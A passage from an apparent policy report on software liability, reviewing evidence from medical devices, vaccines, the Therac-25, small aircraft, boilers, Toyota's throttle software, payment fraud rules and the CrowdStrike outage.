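Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced large groups of lawsuits over a device, about 215,000 cases in all. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was roughly 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product of the same type. Its rivals in that type of product also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and neither the company's other products nor its patenting slowed.

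Part of the delay may come from how lawyers prove a defect. If a company redesigns a device during a lawsuit, the patients' lawyers may be able to use the change as evidence that the original design was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a device.

The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve deaths or injuries, though this could be partly because publicity about the lawsuits led hospitals to report more minor faults. But the companies also filed more patents related to safety. An earlier study by the same economists found that when states reduced doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors had become less interested in paying for safer equipment.

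Safety can also improve when the law stays the same. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans because the scanner was set incorrectly. News coverage alarmed patients and hospitals. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that patents for reducing or controlling radiation then more than doubled relative to patents for other features of the same kinds of machine. Some new features were simple, such as alerts that warned the operator about a high dose. Others built the image differently, which reduced the dose much further but was slower and gave a poorer picture. Hospitals performed fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner, so manufacturers could make money from safety. Manufacturers not involved in the accidents also improved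 their machines.

An alert about an unusually large dose might have prevented harm from both Insulet's decimal fault and the scanner overdoses. A software company facing lawsuits might add such checks for the same reasons as a device maker. It might also hesitate to release a fix that lawyers could use against it. That delay would be much worse in software, because attackers can exploit a known flaw within days. American courts often exclude later repairs as evidence of an earlier defect, and a software liability law would need to make that protection clear.

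The scanner case is less encouraging for ordinary business software. A hospital can read the dose on a scanner's display and compare it with another manufacturer's, but a customer choosing accounting software can't see how many bugs it contains. Publicity is therefore less likely to reward a company for testing more, so there is more need for liability. Patents and FDA applications are also only rough proxies for testing, since a software company could test far more thoroughly without inventing anything.

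### Compensation for vaccine injuries

In 1986 Congress largely replaced ordinary lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a federal compensation program. Parents had been suing the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. The lawsuits were expensive, several manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and health officials feared a shortage. Later research did not support most of the claims about brain damage.

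Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person must first apply for compensation through a federal court. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the applicant has to prove that it did. The payment covers medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax on each dose, which since 1997 has been 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

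Dissatisfied applicants can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine differently. Applicants can still sue over badly made batches.

The scheme made manufacturers' costs predictable and spared injured children from having to prove a defect. But it gives a manufacturer almost no financial reason to make a vaccine safer, because a company that halves its vaccine's side effects still pays the same tax on each dose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent in *Bruesewitz* that the decision left nobody to make sure manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The majority thought federal agencies could do it. The act also required doctors and manufacturers to report possible injuries, and in 1999 such reports helped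 reveal that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel blockage. Its manufacturer withdrew it within months.

Innovation continued under the scheme. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the 1990s, though Japan had used such vaccines since 1981 and the earlier lawsuits may have encouraged the change. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied three policies, including the 1986 fund, that increased the use or profitability of existing vaccines. Galasso and Luo report her finding that clinical trials of new vaccines rose two and a half times. Because the other two policies directly increased demand for vaccines, the figure is weak evidence of the effect of liability alone.

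A similar fund for software would pay victims faster than the courts, but it would not make companies test more if they all paid the same rate. Contributions would have to rise with a company's record of failures, as a good insurer's premiums do. Vaccines also suit this kind of scheme unusually well. The FDA examines each one before it goes on sale, the list of plausible injuries is short, and each vaccinated child helps protect other people, so the public has a reason to share the cost. Most software has no regulator to demand safety if the courts no longer do, and nobody could list everything a general-purpose AI model might do wrong.

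### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

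AECL's earlier Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to the software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL did not consider programming errors because it assumed testing had already reduced them.

The Therac-25 fault that killed two patients in Tyler, Texas, depended on how quickly the operator typed. She entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program registered the correction but another did not, so the beam no longer matched the position of the equipment that was supposed to control it. The display showed an underdose, but the first patient had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose of 180. The Therac-20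 contained the same bug, but its protective circuits prevented an overdose and the only result was a blown fuse.

AECL could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, managed it by practising with the operator until he could type fast enough. Between November 1985 and February 1987, AECL faced a lawsuit and several demands from regulators, and its responses to them were very different:

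| Date | Demand | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | A patient burned in Georgia sues | No investigation |
| November 1985 | Canadian regulators ask for an independent check on the machine's position and a full stop after certain faults | Adds no independent check, and cuts the number of times an operator can resume treatment from five to three |
| July 1986 | The FDA, having declared the machine defective, asks for a detailed test plan | Sends documents without a plan in September, then a plan in November |
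| February 1987 | The FDA asks AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment, and requires a hardware lock | Tells them to stop, and adds hardware protection to its repair plan |

AECL received the first lawsuit four months before the first overdose in Tyler. Leveson and Turner write that the lawsuit should have triggered an immediate response. Yet when AECL's staff visited Tyler after the first accident there, they told Hager that they knew of no other overdoses. AECL settled the first lawsuit, and another from a patient's family in Yakima, Washington, out of court. It had not analysed the software in 1983 despite the threat of liability, and it still did not look for a bug after it was sued in 1985.

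Regulators were not automatically more effective, since AECL also put off requests from Canadian regulators. The FDA's power to declare the machine defective and reject successive repair plans seems to have changed the company's behaviour. AECL admitted in September 1986 that "no single test plan and report exists for the software". The FDA insisted that AECL repeat rigorous tests after every change to the program. It also checked the results, and one reviewer noticed that AECL's data seemed to prove that a repair did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. A new safety analysis in 1987 then found four potentially hazardous parts of the system that the repair plan had missed.

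Hospitals deserve much of the credit too. Leveson and Turner describe the repair process as "user driven", because their physicists found the faults, shared information with one another and pressed AECL for better protection. When the physicists asked for the source code, AECL refused.

The lawsuits did produce information. AECL's quality manager testified in one of them that the company had found a problem with the same editing key at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner used such testimony in their investigation, but they also complain that fear of liability makes companies reluctant to reveal details of serious mistakes.

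AECL refitted the machines with the safety devices the FDA required, and *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003) records no further accidents with them. The FDA extended its guidance to software, and a 1990 law required hospitals to report serious problems with devices. But in *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson judged the FDA's later efforts weak. Overdoses from other radiation machines had continued, and she warned that companies may stop trying once they have satisfied a standard.

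A court could ask a software company for what the FDA asked of AECL: a written test plan, new tests after every change, and a safeguard that still works when the main program fails. For an insulin app, that safeguard might be a dose limit built into the pump, separate from the app. But the FDA could intervene while AECL was still repairing the machine, whereas the lawsuits ended in payments that did not require AECL to change anything. Most software has no regulator with such powers, so a liability rule would have to bring about more of these changes without one.

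Liability might deter other software makers more than it deterred AECL. AECL was owned by a government, so it had less to fear from a large award than a private company would, and only six patients had possible claims. A fault in an app with millions of users could bring thousands of claims at once, which would be much harder to settle quietly.

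## What did liability change in aircraft, cars and other engineered products?

In 1994 the US Congress stopped most people from suing the manufacturer of a small plane more than 18 years old, but kept the old rule for younger planes. This gave researchers an unusually clean test of what happens when the law removes liability, because they could compare similar planes on either side of the age limit.

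### Why Congress limited lawsuits over old planes

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft not flown by airlines) in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna, Piper and Beech, the main American makers of single-engine planes, said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per plane. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes, and Piper went bankrupt.

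Planes last for decades, and a manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built. Ed Bolen, who worked on the bill as a Senate aide and later ran the manufacturers' association, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that the companies usually won, but spent an average of $500,000 per case to prove that a plane built 40 years earlier was sound. He also says that nobody wanted to buy Piper out of bankruptcy because its future claims were impossible to estimate. Supporters of a time limit on lawsuits argued that a plane's many years of flying had proved its design. The sponsors bargained over the length of the limit with Senator Howard Metzenbaum. They had already moved from 12 years to 15, and when they resisted 18, he replied that he had started from no limit at all.

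The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. Its 18-year limit on lawsuits runs from the aircraft's first delivery, and each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. The act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly hid required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if that information bears on the accident. People on the ground and patients on board for emergency treatment can still sue.

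Production recovered to 2,816 aircraft by 2000, and Cessna went back to making piston planes. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. GAO's panel of six experts rated the act as the main cause of the recovery, though three were officials of aviation associations. The panel also credited a strong economy and a new way for businesses to share ownership of a plane. It had blamed the earlier slump on recessions and changing leisure habits as well as liability. The average price of a new piston plane still rose after the act, from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999. Production also did not return to its old level. The manufacturers' association, GAMA (2026), reported 3,230 new aeroplanes in 2025, even with foreign companies included.

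Liability could discourage a company from building new planes because each one could bring lawsuits for 40 years, a period the act cut to 18. Cessna owed damages for its 1950s planes whether or not it built any more, but old liabilities can also hold back production by deterring investors, as Piper's did. A software company whose early versions still run in thousands of offices could have the same difficulty.

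### How owners and pilots responded

When liability changes, manufacturers and users usually both adjust, so it is hard to tell which group caused a change in accidents. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok used the 1994 act to isolate the users' response. A manufacturer could not redesign a plane it had delivered 18 years earlier, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably came from the people who flew and maintained the plane.

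The two economists followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 with younger ones, before and after the act, and adjusted for age, model and year of manufacture. Removing the manufacturer's liability reduced the risk of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 accidents a year per 1,000 planes to 6.6. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same drop. When the economists repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, they found no effect, as expected. A comparison of only planes aged 17 and 19 also showed a drop, but it was not statistically significant. In the paper's final version, the reduction is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2013).

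Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous and was already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok had to use accident records, which underrepresent careful pilots because they crash less. They therefore concentrated on accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. In those accidents, the crews of older planes were more likely after the act to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected in the past year.

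Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. It is a little surprising in pilots, who already have their own lives at stake. This may be partly because an injured passenger who could no longer sue Cessna was more likely to sue the pilot or owner.

The effect on serious accidents is less certain. In the 2008 version of the study, only minor accidents fell, and by nearly 100%, a drop that Helland and Tabarrok considered too large. Their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year is shaky because it assumes that fatal accidents fell in proportion. Tabarrok's summary of the final version reports that both minor and serious accidents fell where no mechanical failure was involved. The study also counts accidents per plane rather than per hour flown, so some of the improvement comes from less flying. This fits Shavell's example of the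 man who mows too often because somebody else pays for his accidents.

The study holds the manufacturers' designs constant, so it can't show whether liability makes companies design or test more carefully. It does support Beard and colleagues' concern about software that users install and maintain themselves. A business that decides when to install security fixes can prevent some losses itself, as a pilot can. But a patient can't see how an insulin app reads ".2", so making her bear the loss would do little to help her prevent it.

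### Did manufacturers make safer planes and cars?

Most of the evidence on manufacturers comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability lawsuits multiplied. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects it. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin found that small-aircraft makers' liability costs rose about ninefold in a decade without a matching fall in fatal accidents. In Martin's figures, the accident rate fell faster between 1950 and 1969, before strict liability, than between 1970 and 1989.

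That comparison is weak. The easiest safety improvements usually come first, so the decline might have slowed anyway, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the lawsuits. It is also hard to detect an effect in aircraft, because the FAA regulates them closely and their buyers care strongly about safety.

Liability may even have caused accidents indirectly. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that liability made new planes so expensive that people kept flying old ones or built their own from kits. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. This estimate assumes that liability caused a 90% fall in sales, whereas GAO's experts thought other causes mattered too. But the mechanism is plausible, and the same thing could happen with software if higher prices led customers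 to keep using versions that no longer receive security fixes.

For cars, John Graham looked for a link between liability and road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found essentially none. He also studied five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto and the roll bar of a Jeep. Manufacturers had acted mainly because they feared for their reputations and regulators pressed them. After much publicity about exploding Pintos, for example, Ford changed the tank to meet stricter federal rules and voluntarily modified older Pintos that the rules did not cover. Graham concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements, but might have been enough to bring about some of them or speed them up.

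Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can reveal a danger to customers and regulators. When that happens, some of the effect attributed to reputation is due to liability. The carmakers Graham studied were also subject to an agency that could order a recall, which most software companies are not.

### Research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that across manufacturing industries, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products when those costs were low or moderate, but with less of both when they were very high relative to sales. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research and development spending as a share of sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies feared claims about defective designs.

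Galasso and Luo found that medical device makers launched fewer products while facing mass lawsuits. Those companies may have been past the turning point, and DuPont may have been too when it stopped selling plastic for implants.

It is hard to tell how much liability encourages research, because research may also attract lawsuits. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, notes that industries with fast-changing technology also have higher liability costs. He is more pessimistic than the 15% figure suggests. He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades, perhaps because liability raises the price of products that protect people. That study covered several kinds of reform at once, so it is weak evidence about product liability alone.

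Most software companies pay very little in damages, which puts them at the low end of Viscusi and Moore's curve. If the pattern holds for software, a modest increase in liability should lead to more research. But it might not lead to more testing, which is a separate expense. A single flaw in a very widely used program could also push its maker to the high end of the curve, where more liability leads to less research.

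### Steam boilers

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and American governments tried liability before detailed rules. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,500 people in the United States by 1848. An 1838 act of Congress required inspections but didn't specify what inspectors should check. It also required courts to presume that a boat's owner was negligent whenever a boiler burst, unless the owner could prove otherwise. That presumption came close to strict liability, yet boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress set pressure limits, required a pressure test and created a corps of federal inspectors, and deaths from explosions then fell for some years.

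Boilers on land had no such law. In 1864 a boiler at a New York paper mill exploded and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings. The neighbour, Losee, sued both the mill and the boiler's maker. New York's highest court decided both cases in 1873. It held that the mill owed nothing without proof of negligence, because society needed factories and machinery, and that the maker owed nothing to someone who had not bought the boiler.

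Insurers did more than the courts to make these boilers safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 on an English model, sent engineers to examine each boiler before insuring it and regularly afterwards. Owners who ignored the engineers' advice could lose their insurance. The company had reason to inspect carefully because it paid when an insured boiler exploded. Its inspectors also saw thousands of boilers and could learn which designs failed, much as the anaesthetists learned from their pooled claims.

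Insurance was voluntary, though, and inspectors could miss things. In 1905 a boiler with a hidden crack in a riveted seam destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts soon wrote detailed rules for building boilers. Other states began writing different rules, which troubled manufacturers that sold nationally, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a uniform code in 1915. States and cities made it law. Inspectors who check boilers against the code often work for insurers.

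Liability seems to have been the least important of the three influences. Boiler owners bought insurance largely because an explosion would destroy their own factories, so they had a reason to want inspections even without liability to others. A software company loses much less when its program deletes a customer's orders. Without liability, it has little to insure against, so no insurer has a reason to inspect its testing.

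### The software in a Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when, by her account, her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and the brakes would not stop it. The crash injured her badly and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In the Camry, a computer rather than a cable linked the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which lets air into the engine. Bookout and Schwarz's family argued that the software had failed, while Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

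Michael Barr, a software expert whose team had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months, testified for the plaintiffs that one corrupted bit of memory could stop an important task in the program. That task controlled the throttle and ran many of the checks meant to catch throttle faults, so one failure could disable both. A watchdog function, which should have reset the computer, could fail to detect that the task had stopped. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because it relied on software both to run the machine and to keep it safe.

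Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticised how Toyota had developed the program. It contained more than 10,000 global variables, which make faults hard to trace because many parts of a program can change them. He also thought Toyota's code reviews and bug tracking fell short of accepted practice for safety-critical systems, and that more road testing could not make up for this. Toyota had reported about 11 million hours of software testing. If 400,000 cars are each driven for an hour a day, they pass that total in four weeks. Customers can therefore easily encounter a fault too rare for any test to catch, so the design has to stay safe when something fails.

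In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in total and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

*Bookout v. Toyota* showed that a jury would hold a carmaker liable for badly designed software even though nobody had identified the exact bug. The jury only had to think a software fault more likely than not, and the case did not establish what happened in Bookout's car, because a corrupted bit disappears when the computer restarts. NASA had spent ten months studying Toyota's electronics for the American government and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic cause for such accidents, although Barr testified that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had a form of error protection. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed the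 evidence or said how a carmaker ought to test its software. Two weeks before the verdict, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over a fatal crash in another Camry, but that case was about the car's lack of a system to let the brake override the accelerator.

Soon after the verdict, Toyota began negotiating settlements in hundreds of similar cases. It had already started fitting brake overrides after its recalls of 2009 and 2010, and carmakers had agreed an international standard for the safety of their electronics in 2011. The verdict came too late to have caused either change, though the many lawsuits already under way may have contributed. Juries have since also considered driver-assistance software.

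The trial showed other companies that once an expert can read all their code, missing reviews and tangled design become evidence, even if nobody can connect them to the accident. But that examination took a team of specialists and a great deal of money, and few people with smaller losses could afford it.

### Licensed engineers

Some engineers are personally responsible for their designs. In the United States, an engineer needs a state licence to offer services to the public, such as designing a bridge. Getting one usually requires an approved degree, two exams and four years of supervised work. The engineer puts a personal seal on the plans and can lose the licence if the work is bad. An injured person can also sue the engineer for malpractice, but has to prove negligence.

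In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. Under a change made during construction, the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved drawings of the new arrangement without calculating whether the connections could bear the load. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and the project engineer who worked under him.

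Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the people who design cars and aircraft usually need no licence. Society relies instead on product liability and regulators such as the FAA to control their work.

Software engineers have shown little interest in licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed it in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national licensing exam in software engineering began in 2013, attracted 81 candidates in its first five sittings and ended in 2019.

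Courts rarely recognise malpractice by programmers, and judges tend to point out that programmers have no compulsory training, licence or enforceable code of ethics. Bryan Choi thinks these are the wrong criteria. In his view, the law treats doctors as professionals because even good medicine often ends badly, so a court cannot infer carelessness from the result and has to ask what competent doctors normally do. Software is similar because nobody knows how to write a large program without bugs. He would therefore let courts judge programmers by the customs of their profession.

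Judging a software company by industry custom is difficult because programmers agree on much less than structural engineers do. An engineer can calculate the load on a steel connection and compare it with a published limit, but no formula shows how much safety a given amount of code review provides, and competent teams use very different methods. Courts that rely on custom could also approve a low standard if the whole industry tests too little. Strict liability avoids that problem if courts can recognise a defect without asking how the company worked.

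### How software differs from a plane or a boiler

Boilers and small planes change slowly. Cessna still makes the 172, which it introduced in the 1950s. A committee could set the thickness of a boiler's plates and expect the rule to stay useful for years, but a rule about particular programming tools may be out of date before it takes effect. Long use is also much weaker evidence of a sound design in software. A plane's weak part tends to fail from ordinary wear, while a security flaw can do no harm until an attacker finds it, as happened with the decade-old flaw in PHP. An 18-year limit on claims, or the ten-year limit in the European directive, could therefore expire before anybody knew about the defect.

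Aviation authorities also know how often planes crash. American investigators examine every civil aircraft accident, and GAO reported that the general aviation accident rate fell from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flight hours between 1982 and 1998. Helland and Tabarrok's study could not have been done without such records, and insurers need similar ones to set fair premiums. Nobody keeps a comparable count for accounting software. Hosted AI models could be easier to measure, because the developer can log every answer and check a sample for dangerous ones, but outsiders would need access to the results.

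Nearly all the evidence from aircraft, boilers and cars concerns deaths, injuries and wrecked property. People notice a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and a licence agreement cannot easily stop an injured person from suing. When business software miscalculates a bid, the customer may never trace the loss to the software, and contract terms usually block the claim anyway. The possible gain from new liability is larger for business software because its makers face so little pressure now, but the evidence from these older industries is almost no help in estimating that gain.

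Software is easier to repair after sale than aircraft, and of the differences between them, this one most favours holding software companies liable for old products. Cessna can issue repair instructions for a 40-year-old plane, but the owner has to take it to a mechanic. It was therefore reasonable for Congress in 1994 to shift the cost of accidents to owners, who still controlled the risk. A software company can often correct every copy within days. If Congress gave software companies the same protection for old versions, they would lose a reason to keep fixing programs that many customers still use.

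## What have software and AI companies done when failures became costly?

Lawsuits against a software company usually come with bad publicity, angry customers and questions from regulators, so it is hard to tell which one made the company change. The best evidence on liability comes from payments, where a new rule sometimes moved the cost of fraud from one party to another while little else changed. The evidence from chatbots, Tesla and the security company CrowdStrike is more recent and more directly about software, but the causes are harder to separate.

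### Who paid for cash-machine fraud

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, compared how Britain and the United States decided who bears the loss when a bank customer denies making a withdrawal. An American court had accepted a customer's word over that of her bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then adopted a rule close to strict liability, requiring banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

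British banks denied that their systems could be at fault. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. One taxi driver faced prosecution for stealing £50 from a colleague after the colleague found an unexplained withdrawal. The case collapsed when the defence demanded evidence about the bank's security and the bank backed down.

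According to Anderson, the American rule cost the average bank about $15,000 a year in false claims by customers, and it encouraged banks to invest in encryption and cameras. In Britain, dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught, and banks kept no central record of complaints to learn from. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. Pressure from a lawsuit later raised the admitted rate to one in 34,000, more than forty times as high. Anderson himself guessed one in 10,000.

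Most of the frauds Ross Anderson studied came from badly implemented systems and poor management, not from attacks on the encryption. An outsider can hardly check whether a bank keeps its staff away from customers' PINs, so a court would struggle to judge whether the bank had been careful. Economic theory predicts that strict liability works better than negligence in that situation. Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote in *Science* in 2006 that British banks had spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who did not expect anyone to take complaints seriously became careless.

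Anderson was an expert witness for customers in a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million (*Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, 2015), so he was not a neutral observer. The comparison also covers only two countries, which differed in more than their refund rules, and British fraud figures were unreliable because the banks were not counting properly. But the banks used similar machines for the same purpose, and the main legal difference was who paid. The comparison is therefore the second-best evidence in this area, after the introduction of chip cards. British banks later limited their customers' liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals to £50, as Anderson noted in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*.

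### Chip cards and petrol pumps

A thief can duplicate a bank card by copying its magnetic stripe. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for each payment. American shops were slow to buy chip readers, partly because the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit of it in a shop. On 1 October 2015 the main card networks changed their contracts to make the shop bear that loss if the customer's card had a chip and the shop could not read it.

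Visa reported that the number of American merchant locations accepting chip cards grew from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than three million by the end of 2018. At merchants that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 76%. The new rule was not the only cause, because chip readers were spreading anyway and big thefts of card data from retailers such as Target had already frightened shops and banks.

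Replacing the card reader in a petrol pump is expensive, so the card networks gave petrol stations a later deadline than other shops and then postponed it twice, to April 2021. Many stations kept their old readers while the banks were still paying for fraud, although they handled the same cards as other shops and had seen the same news about data thefts. This is the best evidence that companies respond to liability itself, but it is imperfect because the stations that waited also faced higher costs and equipment shortages.

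The rule shifted some fraud from in-person to remote card use. According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. A liability rule that covered only some software flaws could similarly lead attackers to look for flaws it didn't cover.

Shops also had an easier task than software companies because they could avoid the loss by buying one existing device, much as a company could qualify for Dempsey's safe harbour by following a list of practices. Chip cards are good evidence that companies will buy a known remedy once they have to pay for the harm, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would search harder for faults that nobody has found yet.

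### Publicity and the speed of patches

Software companies sometimes respond to pressure even when they face almost no liability. In a 2010 study in *Information Systems Research*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compared how quickly vendors released patches for security flaws before and after the public learned of them. They drew their sample from the records of SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports of flaws to vendors and later published them.

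One study estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if vendors fixed 2% of their unpatched flaws each day while the flaws were secret, the average wait would be 50 days. If disclosure raised the daily rate to 5%, the average wait would fall to 20 days. The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

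The result depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between flaws. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the researchers' released figures for 2001 to 2003 and found that the unadjusted comparison did not fit the common belief that publicity speeds up patches. One possible reason is that people who find the most dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and vendors hurry to fix those anyway. Ignoring severity would then make secrecy look more effective than it is.

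This study measures the effect of publicity and does not isolate the effect of liability. Vendors' licences protected them from nearly all claims both before and after disclosure, but disclosure raised the risk that attackers would use the flaw and that customers would blame the vendor. Legal pressure may have a separate effect, since Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, concluded that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. Both studies are about repairs, though, and a company that patches quickly does not necessarily test its next product any better.

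### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike often sends Falcon small files describing new methods of attack, so it can recognise them without a new version of the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the July 2024 outage. A feature CrowdStrike added in February was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information about an event with the descriptions in the files, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st position, so the program never looked for the missing item. The first files sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked normally. CrowdStrike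 also checked new files before release with a separate tool, but had designed it on the mistaken assumption that the program would supply all 21 items.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file that required its Falcon software to check for a specific value in the 21st position of a list. Falcon tried to read that value, went past the end of the list into unrelated memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million computers. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again on every restart until somebody repaired them by hand. Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

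On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the two numbers, and it put the check into use on 27 July. On 25 July it added a second check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. By 6 August it was testing every field with specific values as well as wildcards, and testing each new file before release. It had also begun releasing files to a small trial group first and then to wider groups, stopping if problems appeared. Customers could now decide when and where to accept the files, and two outside firms were reviewing the code.

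These changes to testing and release were substantial, but liability probably had little to do with them. CrowdStrike had started work on them before Delta Air Lines sent its first legal letter on 29 July and sued on 25 October. The company also faced pressure from customers, who could cancel their subscriptions, and from worldwide news coverage of the outage. The effect of liability is therefore harder to separate from other pressures in CrowdStrike's case than in the others here.

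Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and said it lost $550 million but saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer told Transportation Today that the contract would cap any remaining claims in the "single-digit-millions of dollars" (*Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*). That is less than 2% of Delta's net loss. On the day Delta sued, CrowdStrike filed its own suit, asking a federal court to confirm that the contract limited its liability.

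To avoid the cap, Delta has to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. It alleges that CrowdStrike did not do even minimal testing of the file and did not release it in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta try to prove gross negligence, noting its claim that a test "on one computer" would have revealed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike went beyond the access Delta had agreed to. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement authorised its updates.

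Delta had also brought a strict liability claim over a defective product. Transportation Today reports that the judge threw that claim out, but ch-aviation says that the whole lawsuit could proceed except for two claims that Delta had withdrawn. In its filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the parties were still exchanging evidence.

Other claimants have had less success. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had dismissed a class action by airline passengers in June 2025 because a federal law on airlines overrides such claims under state law. An appeal court agreed in May 2026. The lower court also dismissed a lawsuit by CrowdStrike's investors in January 2026. Passengers can still pursue some claims against Delta, according to Caulder (2026).

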